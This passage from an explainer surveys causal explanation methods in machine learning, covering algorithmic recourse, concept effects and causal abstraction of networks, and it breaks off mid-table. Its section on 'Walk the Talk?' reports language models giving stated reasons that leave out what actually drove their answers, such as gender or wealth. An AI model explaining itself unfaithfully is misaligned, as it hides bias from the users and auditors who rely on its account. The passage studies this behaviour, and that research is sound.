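Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, treat each pixel as either visible or masked. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that produces the original label when everything else is masked. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose masking changes the label. They build on the method of *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024). Their algorithms only need to run the classifier.

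For a photograph that a standard classifier labelled "ladybug", Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was sufficient for that label. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a kind of newt, although the whole photograph was still labelled "ladybug". As with "choose" and "even" in the film review, the set was sufficient only for particular values of the rest of the input. They therefore also look for "complete" sets, which are both sufficient and necessary. Their algorithms took about six seconds per image on average to find all their types of explanation, but they are approximate. Chockler and Halpern say that exact computation is intractable for images and that no current approach accounts for causal connections between pixels.

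Whether someone needs a sufficient or a necessary set depends on the task. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses sufficient sets to reproduce a system's failure and necessary sets to find what to change to avoid it. Likewise, an engineer could reproduce Tom's refusal with a low income alone, but would have to change both facts to prevent it.

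When variables do affect one another, the main computational burden is searching for a suitable set $W$ to hold fixed, because the number of candidates grows exponentially. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces this search with random sampling. Its method, probabilistic causal impact, repeatedly picks a possible cause and some variables to hold fixed, then simulates what would happen with and without a change to the cause. The score is an average over these simulations, so causes can matter to different degrees.

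They illustrate it with a bank that rejects women outright and checks credit only for men. Alice has bad credit and the bank rejects her. Changing only her gender or only her credit wouldn't change the result, but her gender is the actual cause because the bank never checked her credit. Their method ranked gender above credit, but it ranked credit first when they didn't hold any variables fixed.

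The method agreed with the theory of actual causation on all ten checks in a simulated model. In an hour on inexpensive hardware, it could handle larger problems than exact enumeration could. Urbaniak and colleagues also applied it to a deployed valuation model trained on millions of data points. The method has two substantial drawbacks. It requires a complete probabilistic causal model, whereas LEWIS needs only a diagram and data. And if very few choices of $W$ show that something is a cause, random sampling may miss them, or take as long to find them as an exhaustive search.

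## What should a person change to get a different outcome?

A counterfactual explanation describes a case that the model would have accepted. To act on it, a refused applicant also needs to know which actions would turn their own case into that one, and changing one feature can change others.

In an invented example, a university adds an applicant's points for work experience, $x_1$, to their points for exam results, $x_2$, and admits anyone with at least 10. An applicant with 4 points for experience and 3 for exams has a total of 7. One of the nearest admitted cases is (7, 3), so the non-causal advice is to gain three points of experience. Whether this advice works depends on how experience affects exam results. Practical work might improve them by helping the applicant understand the material, or it might worsen them by leaving less time for study.

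| Effect of experience on results | Total after raising $x_1$ by 3 | Smallest increase in $x_1$ that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 |
| $x_2 = 0.5x_1 + u$ | 11.5 | 2 |
| $x_2 = -0.5x_1 + u$ | 8.5 | 6 |

If experience raises exam results, the advice works but requires more than necessary. If experience lowers them, the applicant's exam results fall from 3 to 1.5, and the university refuses the applicant again. The applicant would do better to gain three points in the exams directly, which is enough in every row as long as exam results don't affect experience.

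Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore define recourse as the cheapest set of interventions that changes the decision:

$$A^* \in \arg\min_{A \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathrm{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x^A) \neq h(x), \quad x^A \in \mathcal{P}$$

Here $x$ is the person's current features and $h$ is the model's decision. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions possible for this person, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of plausible cases. $x^A$ is the case that would result from the actions $A$, computed by abduction, action and prediction. If experience helps, for example, abduction gives $u = 3 - 0.5 \times 4 = 1$. Setting $x_1$ to 6 then gives $x_2 = 0.5 \times 6 + 1 = 4$, for a total of 10.

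They prove that changing only the features that differ in the nearest accepted case will in general produce that case if and only if those features affect no others. Otherwise the advice may still work, as it does when experience helps, but it isn't guaranteed to. The applicant could also hold the other features fixed, for instance by studying at night to keep their exam results at 3, but that is a second action, and the non-causal advice leaves out its cost.

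Karimi and colleagues tested how much the difference matters by fitting linear causal equations to four features of a German credit dataset. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classed as risky, the non-causal advice was to wait six years. The causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people, non-causal advice required 39% more effort on average for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. The causal advice could not have required more effort than the non-causal advice, because they calculated both efforts in the same causal model and the causal method finds the minimum. The experiment shows how large the gap can be if the fitted equations are right.

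The causal formulation also distinguishes features that a person can change directly from those they can change only indirectly. Nobody can edit their own credit score, for example, but it may rise after they pay off a debt. An action may add to a feature's usual causes instead of replacing them, as when somebody borrows from their family while continuing to save from their salary. One action can also affect several features, as when taking a better-paid job changes both income and length of employment.

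The plausibility constraint $\mathcal{P}$ addresses a concern Laugel and colleagues raised in 2019, that the nearest accepted case may lie where the model has no relevant training data and its output is an accident of the fitting. They called a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without crossing the decision boundary. This is a useful check on the model, but it doesn't show that the applicant can reach the case. Many successful applicants might have scores of (7, 3), but our applicant still couldn't reach those scores through experience alone if experience lowers their exam results.

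### When the causal model is only partly known

Universities and banks rarely know the equations that connect people's features. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without the true equations, recourse cannot in general be guaranteed, even with unlimited data from experiments. The exception is when the features a person acts on affect no others.

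The refused applicant would get the bank's loan with an income of £36,250 if savings rise with income as usual. But if the effect of thrift reverses above £35,000, which no data could rule out, the applicant would score only 25 at that income.

Karimi and colleagues therefore aim for a high probability of success. They propose two methods, both of which need the causal graph and assume that no unmeasured variable affects two of the features. The first uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that averages over many possible functions instead of choosing one. This method assumes that each feature is a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, and it produces a range of outcomes for the individual. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action among people who match the individual on every feature that the action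 can't affect.

Both methods look for the cheapest action that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[s(X^A)] \;\ge\; 0.5 + \gamma\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[s(X^A)]}$$

where $s$ is the model's score between 0 and 1, and 0.5 is the pass mark. The uncertain outcome $X^A$ replaces the single case $x^A$. A larger $\gamma$ demands a wider safety margin, which makes the advice more reliable and more expensive.

The methods were tested on simulated loan applicants, each described by seven features. Because the equations behind the simulation were known, it was possible to check whether each recommended action would have worked.

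| Source of the advice | Success, linear classifier | Success, neural network | Success, random forest | Cost, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Single best linear fit | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| Single best nonlinear fit | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Effect on similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

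The size of a change is measured as a percentage of each feature's range. The single fits probably did badly on the linear classifier because the smallest successful change lands exactly on the pass mark, so a small error in the equations can cause a refusal. The Gaussian process avoided this, but its recommended changes were 14% larger than those based on the true equations. In a smaller simulation where the noise wasn't additive, its success rate fell to 95%, while the method based on similar people reached 100%.

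The methods had the correct causal graph in all these tests. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) is about the harder case where the graph is uncertain too. Sometimes an applicant can still find a change that works. For example, someone who doesn't know whether work experience will help or hurt their exam results can aim for better exam results, since three extra points are enough either way. But if exam results might affect work experience, three extra points may not be enough.

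Background conditions can also change between the first application and the next. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a student who fails an exam without having attended office hours, then attends office hours and retakes the exam two weeks later. The student's ability is much the same, but their sleep and stress may have changed. Earlier causal methods mostly treat the second attempt as an exact counterfactual, with every background condition unchanged.

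This can matter even in the simplest cases. When experience helps, the university applicant's $u = 1$ means their exam results are a point better than their experience would predict. If that point reflects ability, two more points of experience are enough. If it was luck, and $u$ will average 0 next time, the applicant needs 2.67 more points of experience just to have an expected total of 10.

Plečko and colleagues model the first and second outcomes as related but not identical. Under certain stability conditions, they can estimate the effects of recourse from ordinary records by assuming that the dependence between the two outcomes follows a form called Frank's copula. If an institution has before-and-after records of the same people, they can estimate how strong the dependence is and test whether the assumed form fits. If it doesn't, another of their algorithms learns the effects directly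 from those records. Lenders see many people apply twice, so these records may be easier to get than the true equations.

### Changing the prediction or changing the outcome

A person can win approval from a model without becoming better qualified. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who are likely to have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops has fewer symptoms and may get in, but is just as infectious. Ordinary causal recourse can also recommend this, because it models how features affect one another but leaves out the outcome being predicted.

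König and colleagues call a favourable prediction "acceptance" and a favourable real outcome "improvement". Their method looks for the cheapest action that makes improvement likely enough:

$$\min_a \; \mathrm{cost}(a, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(Y = 1 \mid do(a), x) \ge \gamma$$

$Y = 1$ means the person really is in the desired state, for example uninfected or able to repay, and $\gamma$ is now the required probability. Only causes of $Y$ can change it, so the method recommends vaccination and never cough drops.

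Improvement also brings acceptance if the model can recognise it. Suppose that the scores of people who follow the advice average at least $\gamma$, as they should if the scores are accurate probabilities. Let $t$ be the pass mark and $\eta$ the share of these people whom the model accepts. Accepted people score at most 1 and the others at most $t$, so $\gamma \le \eta + (1-\eta)t$, which gives

$$\eta \ge \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

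A 95% chance of improvement and a pass mark of 0.5 therefore guarantee at least a 90% chance of acceptance, provided the model's scores stay accurate. That is a substantial assumption, because an action can change the relationship between the features and the outcome. König and colleagues prove that an optimal model's scores stay accurate on average for groups of similar people if those people act only on causes of $Y$ and no common causes are missing from the data. For advice based on an individual's full causal model, König and colleagues construct a predictor that also uses the person's earlier features.

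In one experiment, a model predicted programmers' skill from their experience, degree and GitHub activity. The advice from counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse was to make the GitHub profile look busier. The original model accepted everyone who did so, but almost nobody became more skilled. Improvement-focused advice was to get a degree or more experience, and 93–98% of the people who followed it became skilled.

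The improvement-focused advice mostly had far higher costs, averaging 4.7 to 11.2 compared with 0.1 to 1.3 in all but one of the other settings. However, König and colleagues set the cost of each change themselves, assigning 5 to a unit of experience or education and 0.0001 to a GitHub commit. The experiment shows what happens when gaming has a low cost, but not how common that is.

When every feature was a cause of the outcome, ordinary causal recourse led to improvement for only 43–49% of people. It targets a score of 0.5, and an accurate score of 0.5 means an even chance of being qualified.

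A lender may have reason to withhold easy advice that would get an applicant approved without making them more likely to repay. König and colleagues argue that a lender who guarantees to honour such advice commits itself to misclassifying people, while advice without a guarantee may no longer work by the time somebody has followed it. They allow that gaming a model in this way may be justified if the model serves a morally questionable purpose. They also separate recourse, which means acting to get a different decision, from contesting a decision. For example, a visitor turned away because of a spurious link between their country of origin and Covid needs to know about that link to contest the decision, even though they can't change where they come from.

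### Can good advice spoil itself?

Institutions regularly retrain their models, and people who follow advice become part of the new data. If thousands of job applicants use tools that generate daily GitHub commits, commits will stop predicting skill, and the next model may ignore them. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways in which advice can undermine itself this way, provided there are no unmeasured common causes. People may change effects of the outcome, such as commits, or the advice may depend on those effects even if it only tells people to change causes.

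One of their examples shows the second way. An employer hires people from groups in which at least half are qualified. It accepts everyone with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified, and rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. It advises those it rejects to get a degree, which does help. But they tend to have less autonomy, an unrecorded trait that matters for the job, and only 18% of them are qualified even after getting the degree. If they make up 20% of the data for the next model, the share of qualified people among those with both a degree and GitHub activity falls to about 43%. The new model then rejects everyone in that group, including people who already had degrees.

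Such failures seem to be uncommon for improvement-focused advice. König and colleagues tested it on five kinds of simulated data and a real dataset on first-year college grades, assuming that acting on effects took less effort than acting on causes. In the college data, retraining cut the acceptance rate by nearly 80% for people who had followed counterfactual explanations or ordinary causal recourse. Acceptance rates for people who had followed improvement-focused advice didn't change in any setting. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and Jabbari, 2026) found that models trained to account for people's causal responses gave them less incentive to manipulate non-causal features.

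### What does a change cost?

All these methods minimize the effort a change requires, and most of them measure effort by how far the features move. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera explain that distance is a poor measure because a feature that changes as a consequence of something else takes no extra effort, while keeping a feature constant can take effort but adds no distance. In one of their examples, a $10,000 raise that also increases savings moves a person farther from their original case than a $5,000 deposit does, yet by their measure it takes about half as much effort.

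Their measure is still based on distance, because it divides each direct change by the feature's range in the data. The range describes how much people differ, not how hard it is for one of them to change. Dividing by the typical spread instead has the same flaw. For the bank's refused applicant, that method counts earning £6,250 more as slightly easier than repaying £5,000 of debt. Someone on a fixed salary who is about to inherit money would find the repayment much easier.

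In decision theory, cost is part of a person's utility, so it should be weighed against what they would gain. If approval is worth $B$ to them, the expected utility of an action, compared with staying refused, is

$$P(\text{approval} \mid do(a)) \times B - \mathrm{cost}(a)$$

Suppose one plan costs 10 and has a 95% chance of success, and another costs 4 and has a 70% chance. The safer plan has the higher expected utility for somebody who values the loan at 40 (28 versus 24), but the cheaper plan is better for somebody who values it at 20 (10 versus 9). If the loan is worth only 5, both plans have negative expected utility and the person should do neither. A method that fixes the required probability in advance in effect makes this trade-off for the applicant. If it requires a 90% chance of success, it would recommend the safer plan to all three people.

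Asking people to choose between plans can show how hard different changes are for them. If an applicant would rather repay £5,000 than find a job that pays £6,250 more, the repayment is easier for them, and further choices would narrow down how hard they find other changes. It may also help to ask what a person can't do at all. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) argues for letting such constraints vary between individuals. Rules for a whole population can exclude changes like becoming younger, but not a house move that is impossible for one applicant because they care for a parent.

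### Do the reasons in a refusal letter help?

American lenders must give people the "principal reasons" for refusing them credit. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, report that lenders typically list the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. They propose scoring each feature by how often changing it would lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x + a) = \text{approve} \mid a \in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

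$A_j(x)$ contains every feasible change to feature $j$, along with any changes that necessarily follow from it, such as the increase in age that comes with a longer account history. Suppose a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Without a guarantor, the model would approve them if they had two loans or none, but not if they had one. Two of the three possible reductions work, so the number of loans has a score of 2/3. If finding a guarantor always works, that feature has a score of 1. Age has a score of 0 because nobody can choose to change it.

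Cheon and colleagues tested this on three public lending datasets, listing up to four features for each refused person. A logistic regression model refused 56.1% of the 5,842 people in a FICO dataset. Of those refused, 41.0% could get approval by changing one feature, 36.8% would have to change at least two, and 22.2% could not get approval whatever they changed. With an XGBoost model, this last share rose to 53.1%. A lender's choice of model can therefore matter more to refused applicants than how it explains the refusal.

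For the logistic regression, 92.7% of LIME explanations and 77.3% of SHAP explanations listed no feature that would reverse the refusal if changed by itself. This is partly because no such feature existed for 59% of the refused people. Among those who did have one, SHAP listed at least one for about 55% and LIME for about 18%. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, raised SHAP's figure to about 72%. In a smaller German dataset, however, SHAP listed no such feature for anybody, although 74.2% of the refused people had one.

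Explanations based on responsiveness scores list only features that a person can change to get a different outcome, so they pass this test by design. When no single change is enough, the person gets no list, and the lender can tell them that they would need to change several things or that nothing would help.

A high score doesn't show how far or in which direction to change a feature, because the probability is for a change picked at random and people don't act at random. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of their available credit whom an XGBoost model would approve if they used 66% but not if they used 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could get approval only by earning at least $581 less. A letter that listed "income" without a direction would mislead that applicant. Cheon and colleagues suggest adding thresholds to the explanation, or listing only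 features for which any change past some point works, in the direction people would expect.

They also suggest a version of the score that accounts for people's preferences by adding up the difficulty of every successful change to a feature. As written, this doesn't rank features by how easy they are to change. A feature with no successful changes gets zero, and one with many easy options can get the same total as one with a single hard option. The difficulty of the easiest successful change would be a better guide for someone who knows exactly what to do, while responsiveness scores are more useful to someone who has only been given the name of a feature.

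## How can causal questions be asked about text, images and a network's internal parts?

The question "What if this feature were different?" is clear when the feature is income, but much less clear for an image classifier, whose inputs are pixels. Darkening one pixel would almost never change the output. A single word means more to us than a single pixel, but its effect depends on the words around it. Deleting "not" makes a review more negative if the phrase was "not bad" and more positive if it was "not good".

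An explanation's level of abstraction is the choice of variables used to state it. Suppose a classifier reads a handwritten 7 as a 1. The image has 784 pixels, and changing any single one leaves the label at 1, but drawing a longer bar across the top changes it to 7. At the level of strokes, the explanation is that the bar was too short. It could also be stated at the level of pixels, as a list of about twenty that would have had to be darker. That list is accurate, but it wrongly suggests that those exact pixels matter, when a slightly higher or thicker bar would also have worked. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) repeats a philosopher's example of the same mistake. If a bird pecks at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one.

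The stroke explanation might be wrong about this classifier, even if it seems natural to us. We can check by drawing the longer bar in several ways. If only one of them changes the label, the classifier is responding to something other than the bar's length.

### Changing a concept in a text or an image

The same approach works for text. To find out how a concept affects a model's output, an analyst changes the concept, keeps the rest of the text the same and runs the model again. If $x$ is a text in which the concept has the value $c$, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the text as it would have been with the value $c'$, the effect on this prediction is

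$$f(x_{c \to c'}) - f(x)$$

Averaging over many texts gives the concept's average effect, which describes the model's general behaviour.

The difficulty is producing $x_{c \to c'}$. Suppose a classifier predicts three stars for the review "The pasta was cold but the waiter was charming." With "The pasta was delicious and the waiter was charming", it predicts four, so the food accounts for one star. But if whoever rewrites the review also changes "charming" to "unforgettable", the prediction might rise to five. The analyst would then credit the food with two stars, one of which came from the change in how the waiter was described. Similarly, an image generator that adds a beard to a face may also make the face older, if most bearded people in its training images were older.

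Whether a change counts as a mistake depends on the question. A bad meal may put diners in a worse mood, so that they also criticise the waiter. An analyst asking the model-level question of how the words about food affect the classifier should leave the comments about the waiter unchanged. For the system-level question of how the meal itself affects the prediction, those comments should change too.

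CEBaB, an early benchmark for concept effects in text that Abraham and colleagues released in 2022, uses the system-level view. Geiger and colleagues describe its causes as the food, service, noise and ambiance of a real restaurant visit, which affect the text of a review. A classifier predicts a star rating from that text, and explanation methods have to estimate how much each cause affects the prediction. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* reports that when CEBaB came out, existing methods generally did no better than simple baselines. The lab's researchers then got the best results at the time by using interventions to train a second model.

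The causal discovery method of Sani and colleagues avoids faulty edits because it can use unedited images that people have labelled with meaningful features, such as a bird's wing colour or fluid around a patient's lungs. However, someone has to label the images, and the method explains only the classifier's behaviour across many of them. It can show that fluid around the lungs affects predictions of pneumonia, but not whether the fluid changed the prediction for a particular patient.

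### Do a language model's stated reasons match what moved its answer?

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary words, and concept effects make it possible to check those explanations. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, personality and skills, but never gender.

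For each concept $C$ in a question $x$, Matton and colleagues compare two numbers. The first is the concept's effect on the model's answers $Y$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|} \sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

$\mathcal{C}'$ is the set of alternative values. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are the same. In the nurse example, the share choosing the first candidate rises from 26% to 70%, so the effect of gender is $0.70 \ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 \ln(0.30/0.74) \approx 0.42$. The second number is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered, which for gender is 0%. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in a question. It is 1 if the model cites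 concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative if it tends to cite concepts that matter less.

Matton and colleagues used 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write the counterfactual versions. They then collected 50 responses to each version from three models, and reduced noise with a statistical model that pools information across similar concepts. The brackets give 90% credible intervals.

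| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to support a ranking, and newer models have replaced all three. The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a low-income man at a bake sale asks for help with measurements while a rich man who is also helping checks the oven, and the model is asked which of them is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this was undetermined. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03, and never cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the question didn't mention wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton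 and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model decline to answer when a question includes information about social identity, and that its explanations hide this.

One medical question was about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, 0.32, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It mentioned her vital signs in every explanation, although their effect was only 0.07.

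A high score doesn't rule out this kind of omission. On the bake sale question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 because it cited the most influential concept, the men's tasks. Wealth had an effect of 0.28 on its answers, yet appeared in only 2% of its explanations. Anyone checking a model for bias should therefore look at the effects of individual concepts rather than rely on the score.

The effects can also be wrong. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes makes faulty edits and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. If a patient's notes mention both insulin and high blood sugar, for example, a model could infer diabetes from either. Removing one at a time would suggest that neither matters, just as fixing only one of Tom's two problems at the strict bank didn't change his refusal. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts at once.

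### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

Concept effects show which changes to the input matter, but not how the network turns the input into an output. We can look up every weight and calculation, which Karimi calls an exact causal model of the network. But Karimi notes that nobody can make sense of billions of separate parts, so researchers need to group them into variables that people understand. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a grouping is accurate.

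Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. It always gets the right answer, but we don't know how. One hypothesis is that it first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. This is a small causal model with one intermediate variable, $S$. Suppose we think that a particular group of neurons plays the role of $S$. We can test this with an interchange intervention:

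1. Run the network on a first input, such as (1, 2, 3), which gives 6.
2. Run it on a second input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the activity of the chosen neurons.
3. Run it on the first input again, but replace the activity of those neurons with the recorded activity.

Under the hypothesis, the same swap sets $S$ to $4 + 5 = 9$ and leaves $z$ at 3, so the output should be 12. If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test.

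One test isn't much evidence. To see why, we can work out what the swap would produce if the neurons stored something else. The last column uses a different first input, (1, 3, 5), with the same second input.

| What the neurons store | First input (1, 2, 3) | First input (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 | 14 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 13 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 12 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 9 |

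Only the second swap can distinguish between the three ways of choosing which two numbers to add first. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network and the simpler model give the same output.

The general definition has three parts: a causal model $L$ of the network, a simpler causal model $H$, and a map $\tau$ that turns the activity of the neurons into values of the variables in $H$. In the basic version, each variable in $H$ has its own group of neurons, and some neurons may be left over. $H$ is a causal abstraction of $L$ if, for every intervention $i$ on the network that has a counterpart $\omega(i)$ in $H$,

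$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

$L_i$ is the network's state after intervention $i$, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the simpler model's state after the corresponding intervention $\omega(i)$. Translating $L_i$ into the simpler model's variables must give $H_{\omega(i)}$.

Interchange interventions set a stricter standard than finding that the neurons contain some information. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activity, but a probe can find information that the network never uses. An interchange intervention changes the output only if the network uses what the analyst swapped.

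Networks often spread a quantity over several neurons. Suppose one neuron computes $n_1 = x + y + z$ and another $n_2 = x + y - z$, and the output is $n_1$. Swapping either neuron alone never gives 12 for the first pair of inputs. But $(n_1 + n_2)/2$ equals $x + y$, and $(n_1 - n_2)/2$ equals $z$. If we set the first combination to 9 and keep the second at 3, the output is 12. A method called distributed alignment search looks for such combinations by learning a rotation of the network's activity.

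In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) used this method on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that they trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Up to layer 4, they could find each number stored separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, no hypothesis about a partial sum fitted perfectly, but $x + y$ fitted better than the other two pairs, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has access to $x$ but not $z$ when it reaches $y$.

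Researchers have also applied the approach to harder tasks. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge how pairs of logically complex sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The network based on the language model BERT got 88% right, and its internal structure partly matched the logical rules behind the dataset. The other got 46% right and showed no such structure. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used interchange interventions on a Llama language model and concluded that it uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as days of the week.

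### Can several descriptions pass the same tests?

Suppose a network stores $x$, $y$ and $z$ in three separate neurons and then adds all three at once. An analyst who thinks it adds $x$ and $y$ first can match that sum to the first two neurons. Replacing both neurons' values with those from another input always gives the output this hypothesis predicts. Another analyst who thinks the network adds $y$ and $z$ first can match that sum to the last two neurons and also get 100% accuracy, even though the network computes neither sum as a separate step.

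Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that this is common in very small networks. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, and they wanted to know which one the network used. They tried both of the main strategies in the field:

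- Start with the network. They looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 perfect ones, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each.
- Start with an algorithm. They tested two candidates and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four tasks.

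No experiment could distinguish the earlier models of how thrift affects savings, but analysts can run any experiment they like on a network. The descriptions of the network do equally well because the tests cover only some of the possible interventions.

A more serious objection is that if any map is allowed between a network's activity and the simpler model's variables, then any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. One of the proof's assumptions is that different inputs produce different activity, so no information is lost. A flexible enough map can then rearrange that information to fit whatever algorithm the analyst chooses.

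Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights, which hadn't learned anything. The task was to identify the recipient in sentences such as "Ann and Bob had lunch, and Bob gave a book to...", where the answer is Ann. With a powerful enough map, the random models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, so a perfect score means little unless we know how complicated the map was. They also found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the map's complexity is some evidence of what a network has learned.

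Allowing only linear maps avoids the theorem, but there is growing evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those. Geiger and colleagues prefer not to build linearity into the theory, and instead treat each proposed way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test. Sutter and colleagues' result weakens that position, because the test can no longer fail when the maps are unrestricted.

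Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that explanations don't have to be unique if they let us predict and control the network. An engineer who only wants to swap the first two neurons can use the hypothesis that the network adds $x$ and $y$ first, because it gives the right output every time, but the same hypothesis would mislead someone who wanted to change $y$ alone. Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation. They also accept that larger models might not have this problem, but they think anyone who believes this has to show why.

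The most promising reply seems to be the suggestion by Méloux and colleagues that an explanation should account for all of the network's states, including those it would otherwise leave out. In the network with three separate neurons, we could run the input (1, 2, 3) but give only the neuron for $y$ its value from the input (4, 5, 6). The output would be $1 + 5 + 3 = 9$. Neither of the rival hypotheses has an intermediate variable that corresponds to this swap, but a description with a separate variable for each stored number predicts the result correctly. It also predicts every swap that the other two do, so we have a good reason to prefer it. Larger networks have far too many possible swaps to try them all, and several descriptions may still fit.

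### From the mechanism to a single prediction

A causal abstraction describes a network's mechanism in general, but it can also help explain single predictions. If the adding network computes $x + y$ first, then it gave 6 rather than 12 because that sum was 3 rather than 9. This explanation is only reliable if the abstraction holds for that input, which an average accuracy of 70% or even 90% doesn't guarantee.

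Pîslar and colleagues try to solve this by using different descriptions for different inputs. Their algorithm assigns as many inputs as it can to informative descriptions that meet a chosen level of accuracy. It gives the rest a trivial description that omits the intermediate steps. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, one combination of two descriptions covered 88% of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while each description alone covered less than half.

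For those inputs, we can explain an individual answer by its intermediate steps. But the algorithm groups inputs by which swaps succeed, so it doesn't explain why the network would treat one group differently from another. It also needs the results of swaps between inputs to group them. Running those swaps is feasible for 64 inputs, but a language model in ordinary use constantly receives text that nobody has tested.

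## How can an explanation take account of who is asking and why?

Most of the methods described so far give everyone the same explanation for a given model and case. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no method can be right for everyone, because an explanation is a means to an end and different ends call for different means. Before judging a method, we need to know what it should explain, to whom, and for what purpose.

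Buchholz considers counterfactual explanations suitable for somebody who wants to contest a decision, but not for somebody who wants a different result next time. A loan applicant who is curious about machine learning might ask both why the bank refused them and how its model works inside. These questions need different answers, so knowing who is asking isn't enough to choose an explanation. Buchholz complains that the European Union's data protection law and its draft AI Act required transparency without stating its purpose precisely enough for anyone to tell which methods would achieve it.

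This account helps us choose a method, but one method can produce several true explanations of the same decision, and some may be much more useful than others.

### Two true explanations of one refusal

Watson gives the example of a bank that lends to anyone who is white or wealthy, in a place where the law bans discrimination by race but not by wealth. Alice, who is poor and Black, applies for a loan. The bank refuses and tells her it was because of her finances. This is true, since the bank would have accepted her if she had been wealthy, but it would also have accepted her if she had been white.

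| Applicant | Bank's decision | Prediction from "it refuses poor people" | Prediction from "it refuses Black people" |
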